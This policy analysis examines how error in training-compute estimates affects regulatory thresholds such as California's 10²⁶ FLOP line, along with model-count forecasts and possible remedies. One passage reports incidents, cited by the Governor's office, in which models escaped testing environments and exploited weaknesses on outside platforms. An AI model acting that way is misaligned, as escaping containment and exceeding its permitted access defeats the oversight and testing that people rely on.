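A developer with good records can easily meet a 30% error margin, but anyone who relies on typical values may miss it. In one of the Commission's worked examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, which comes to about 10²³ FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 50%. If the true utilisation were 30%, the true total would be 40% lower, which is outside the margin. An estimator who assumed 38.7%, the middle of Epoch AI's usual range, would be at most 29% out if the true utilisation were within that range.

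The choice of which operations to count can also use up much of the margin. To save memory, some developers recompute intermediate results during the backward pass, which can add as many as 2N operations per token to the usual 6N. The guidelines let providers leave out these extra operations. If a provider's utilisation figure includes them, the provider reports as much as 8ND instead of 6ND, and the true total is up to 25% lower than the reported one.

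### What an outsider can conclude

Take an estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and California's line of 10²⁶. This is Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4, which it marks as speculative. If a developer reported this number with a 30% margin, the lowest possible true value would be 1.05 × 10²⁶, and the model would be above the line. An outsider with the same number can conclude much less. If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale and nothing else is known about the model,

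chance of being above = Φ(log₁₀(estimate / line) / s)

where s is the standard deviation implied by the confidence label and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The results below are calculations from the label widths, not figures that Epoch AI has published.

| Label | s | Chance of being above | Chance if larger models are rarer | Estimate needed to be 95% sure | Estimate that gives a 25% chance |
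|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 73% | 56% | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 0.61 | 61% | 25% | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 58% | 10% | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

To be 95% sure that a model is above a threshold, an outsider needs an estimate 3, 10 or 31 times the threshold, depending on the estimate's label. These are the same factors that define the labels' 90% intervals, because a 90% interval leaves 5% of the probability below its lower end. For California's threshold, an estimate labeled Speculative would have to be six times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knew of. An outsider who accepted that label's error range could therefore hardly be sure that any model was above California's threshold.

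The fourth column replaces the assumption that nothing else is known with the assumption that the number of models falls fivefold for each tenfold rise in compute. A record of 1.5 × 10²⁶ is then more likely to be an overestimate for a smaller model than an underestimate for a larger one, because smaller models are more common. The best guess falls by ln(5) × s² log₁₀ units, which is a factor of 1.4, 3.9 or 21, depending on s.

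For many real records, that correction is too large. It suits an estimate that is a noisy measurement of the true value, such as one based on a misreported chip count. But a tracker who has already considered how large training runs usually are has made some of the correction, and making it again would push the estimate too low. The correction also depends on the comparison group, and Anthropic's flagship models are not a random draw from all AI models. For Claude Opus 4, a reasonable probability of crossing the threshold is somewhere between 10% and 58%.

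A regulator needs to be nearly certain that a model is above the threshold before imposing a fine, but much less certain before sending a letter to ask the developer for its compute figure. If missing a covered model is three times as bad as sending an unnecessary letter, the regulator should send one whenever the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. With no information beyond the estimate and its label, that would justify asking about a model whose Likely estimate is only 3.9 × 10²⁵. Waiting for 95% certainty would make sense only if an unnecessary letter were 19 times as bad as a miss.

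### How many models a line would cover

Errors in the estimates for individual models don't cancel out when counting how many models exceed a threshold. Suppose 80 models used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and 20 used more. If errors put one in ten models from each group on the wrong side of 10²⁶ FLOP, eight are counted as above the threshold and two as below it. The recorded count is then 26 instead of 20.

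More generally, if the number of models falls by a factor r for each tenfold rise in compute and the errors are classical, noise multiplies the count above a line by

exp((ln r)² × s² / 2)

With r = 5, the count is too high by a factor of about 1.1 if every record is Confident, 1.6 if every record is Likely and 2.9 if every record is Speculative.

Adding up each model's chance of being above the threshold, as given in the third column of the table, makes the overcount worse. Those chances ignore the rarity of large models, so summing them spreads out estimates that error has already spread out once, and the overcount grows to 1.2, 2.6 or 8.4. It is better to estimate the distribution of true compute first and then calculate the count from it.

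*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ (both 90% intervals). The second interval extends a factor of 1.8 either side of its geometric midpoint, so an overcount by a factor of 1.6 in the underlying data would cause an error in one direction nearly as large as the stated uncertainty.

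However, the middles of their two intervals differ by a factor of only 2.2. With r = 2.2, the overcount shrinks to 1.03, 1.1 or 1.3. The numbers decline more gently here because a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP should be far below the largest runs by 2028. Noise inflates the count most when a threshold is close to the frontier, where legislators tend to put new ones.

Error of this size matters little for long-range forecasts. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that about 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 would by 2030. With growth that large, a fixed threshold will cover many more models even if the 2026 count is off by half. The error does matter to an official who wants a threshold that covers about 15 models next year.

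Missing records lower the count. If the 26 notable training runs from 2023 without a compute value were as likely to be above the threshold as the 44 with one, a raw count would be too low by a factor of 1.6. This would offset the overcount for Likely records, which is also a factor of 1.6, but the two errors may not cancel in another year.

The count also depends on what officials count as one model. If a developer releases four versions built on one pre-training run, the EU guidelines treat them as one model, while a database may list all four. A forecast based on database entries could therefore overstate the number of models that providers must report, even if every compute figure were exact.

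### Where to set the line

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, which includes the law's threshold. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law will apply and how complex the determination is. It must also consider "external verifiability", with the aim of finding definitions that parties other than the developer can check.

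Compute does well on the first two criteria. How well it does on the third, external verifiability, depends largely on who is checking. As the table above shows, an analyst with press reports and satellite images cannot verify whether a model near the threshold crosses it. An auditor with access to the developer's records could, and Erben and colleagues suggest that companies renting out chips could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing anything proprietary. A definition can therefore be externally verifiable even if the public never learns the figure.

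The Department can only advise the legislature, so changing California's threshold takes a new law. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold itself through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, so a threshold based on poor estimates should be easier to correct there.

A separate, broader state review appeared on 18 November 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), its main proposals are that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. Under the proposals, the state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

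The Governor's office linked the review to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Those incidents are evidence of what models can do, but they provide little evidence about whether 10²⁶ is the right threshold. Standards for all AI companies would make the threshold less important, although the state would still need some way to decide whose models to examine most closely. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. Those decisions may come soon, as *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with the legislature on the review's recommendations from January.

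Anthropic has proposed a much lower threshold. Its draft federal bill, described in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. The technology investor David Sacks objected in October that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm startups. The case for the lower threshold became clearer in December, when Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A 10²⁶ threshold would exclude those models even though they are at the frontier, which is hard to defend.

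Sacks is right that a fixed compute threshold will cover more companies every year, as the model-count forecasts show. But a revenue test can directly address his concern about small companies. SB 53 has a separate category for large frontier developers (annual revenue above $500 million). According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators raised this figure from $100 million to address opposition to the bill.

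Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would also change which models are hard to classify. A model with a Likely estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has a 61% chance of being above 10²⁶ but a 97% chance of being above 10²⁵. Most leading models would no longer be in doubt, but models near 10²⁵ would be. With r = 5, there are about five times as many models near 10²⁵ as near 10²⁶, and their developers are likely to be smaller companies with less capacity to deal with inquiries.

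Smaller runs are also easier to hide. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupies about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days, while a run of 10²⁵ FLOP occupies about 2,900. backslashN sees Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because developers may be able to build dangerous systems on clusters too small to monitor. Any threshold low enough to cover such systems would then be hard to enforce.

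### Whether compute tracks capability closely enough

Even if every model's training compute were known exactly, there would still be a more basic disagreement about how to use compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter that rules out most models with little effort, so that regulators can examine the rest by other means. Erben and colleagues, whose study Heim also co-wrote, consider compute the best available proxy for capability before deployment. They recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of capability.

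Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for compute thresholds to work. She notes that some small models outperform much larger ones, as Llama 3 8B does Falcon 180B. These two models differ less in compute than in parameters. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, but Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. The 6ND rule gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, a fivefold difference. A threshold between those two figures would still have applied only to Falcon, the weaker model.

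Erben and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers have turned to synthetic data, self-play and models that compute for longer while answering. A training total doesn't include the compute used while answering. Frequent updates also make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one.

The "secret sauce" study gives a rough idea of how much the two problems contribute. Among major developers, efficiency varied with a standard deviation of about 0.6 orders of magnitude, although part of that was probably error in the compute figures. A Likely label implies an error of about the same size. Someone who uses a Likely estimate to judge capability therefore faces a combined error of about

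√(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85

orders of magnitude. Perfect compute figures would reduce this to 0.6, which is an improvement of about 30%. Better reporting is worth having, but it cannot turn compute into a precise measure of what a model can do.

Improving algorithms also make it harder to set a threshold, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the sixfold yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A threshold meant to catch every model with that capability would have to fall by a factor of six each year, while one meant to select the leading 10 or 20 models would have to rise as developers train with more compute. Much of the disagreement over whether the threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP comes from people wanting it for different purposes.

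The filter argument is stronger for new dangers, which are likely to appear first in the leading models, than for known ones, because models trained with less compute eventually acquire the same abilities. The California Legislature acknowledged this in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

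Some researchers would replace compute with a direct measure of the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss. But Kaplan recognises that a limit based on loss alone would miss gains from reinforcement learning, such as the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Comparing the remedies

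Some remedies make the compute figure more accurate or allow for its error, while others allow for the fact that compute predicts capability only loosely.

| Remedy | Error in compute | Weak link between compute and capability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Catches models that error would hide | Helps only if the margin is wide |
| Confidential reporting | Greatly reduces the regulator's error | No effect |
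| Audit | Finds omissions and false reports | No effect |
| Rebuttable presumption | No effect in its present EU form | Can release weak models above the line |
| Designation | No effect | Can add strong models below the line |
| Capability tests | No effect | Measure capability more directly |

A safety margin adds few notifications when the estimates are good. If providers had to notify the Commission at 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they would still have to report a model truly above 10²⁵ when their estimate was off by the permitted 30%. With r = 5, they would have to report about 20% more models. A regulator that relied on outsiders' Likely estimates would need a tenfold margin for 95% confidence, which would put about five times as many models above the lowered threshold. A margin that allowed for the most efficient developers would have to be about as large. Officials who want a narrow margin therefore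 need developers' own figures first.

Developers can report those figures to the regulator confidentially. This replaces an uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 31 with one of 30%, and it avoids the main drawback of public disclosure, which is that competitors see the number. Outside researchers benefit only if the regulator publishes summaries, and the approach relies on developers to report honestly and count correctly.

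An auditor can compare the hardware method with the count of operations, as Erben and colleagues propose, since a false report would have to be consistent with both. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two differed by 16% even though Meta was open about its inputs. An auditor could therefore notice a missing stage that had used half as much compute as the reported total, but not one that had added 5%. To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers. California legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 when they narrowed SB 53, but the November 2026 review now recommends mandatory independent oversight. The state has also passed a law to create a register of AI auditors.

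The EU's presumption is rebuttable, so the provider of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider may submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not complete, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures are not grounds for release from those duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Rebuttal corrects for unusually inefficient training and designation for unusually efficient training, though designation works only if someone notices the model.

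A presumption could also help with measurement error if regulators applied it to the compute figure itself. When a credible outside estimate put a model above the threshold, regulators would presume that the law covers the model, and the developer could rebut this with its training records. This is fairer than treating an estimate with a 58% chance of being right as a finding, and it makes the developer responsible for resolving the doubt, which it can do more easily than anyone else.

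Capability tests address Hooker's objection most directly, but they can't be run until a model exists, and contamination and differences in set-up affect their results. They also cost too much to run thoroughly on every model, so a regulator still has to choose which models to test. Testing only those above the line would miss efficient developers just below it. A limited budget would be better spent on testing every model above the line and a sample of those within a factor of ten below it, giving priority to developers whose earlier models scored well for their compute.
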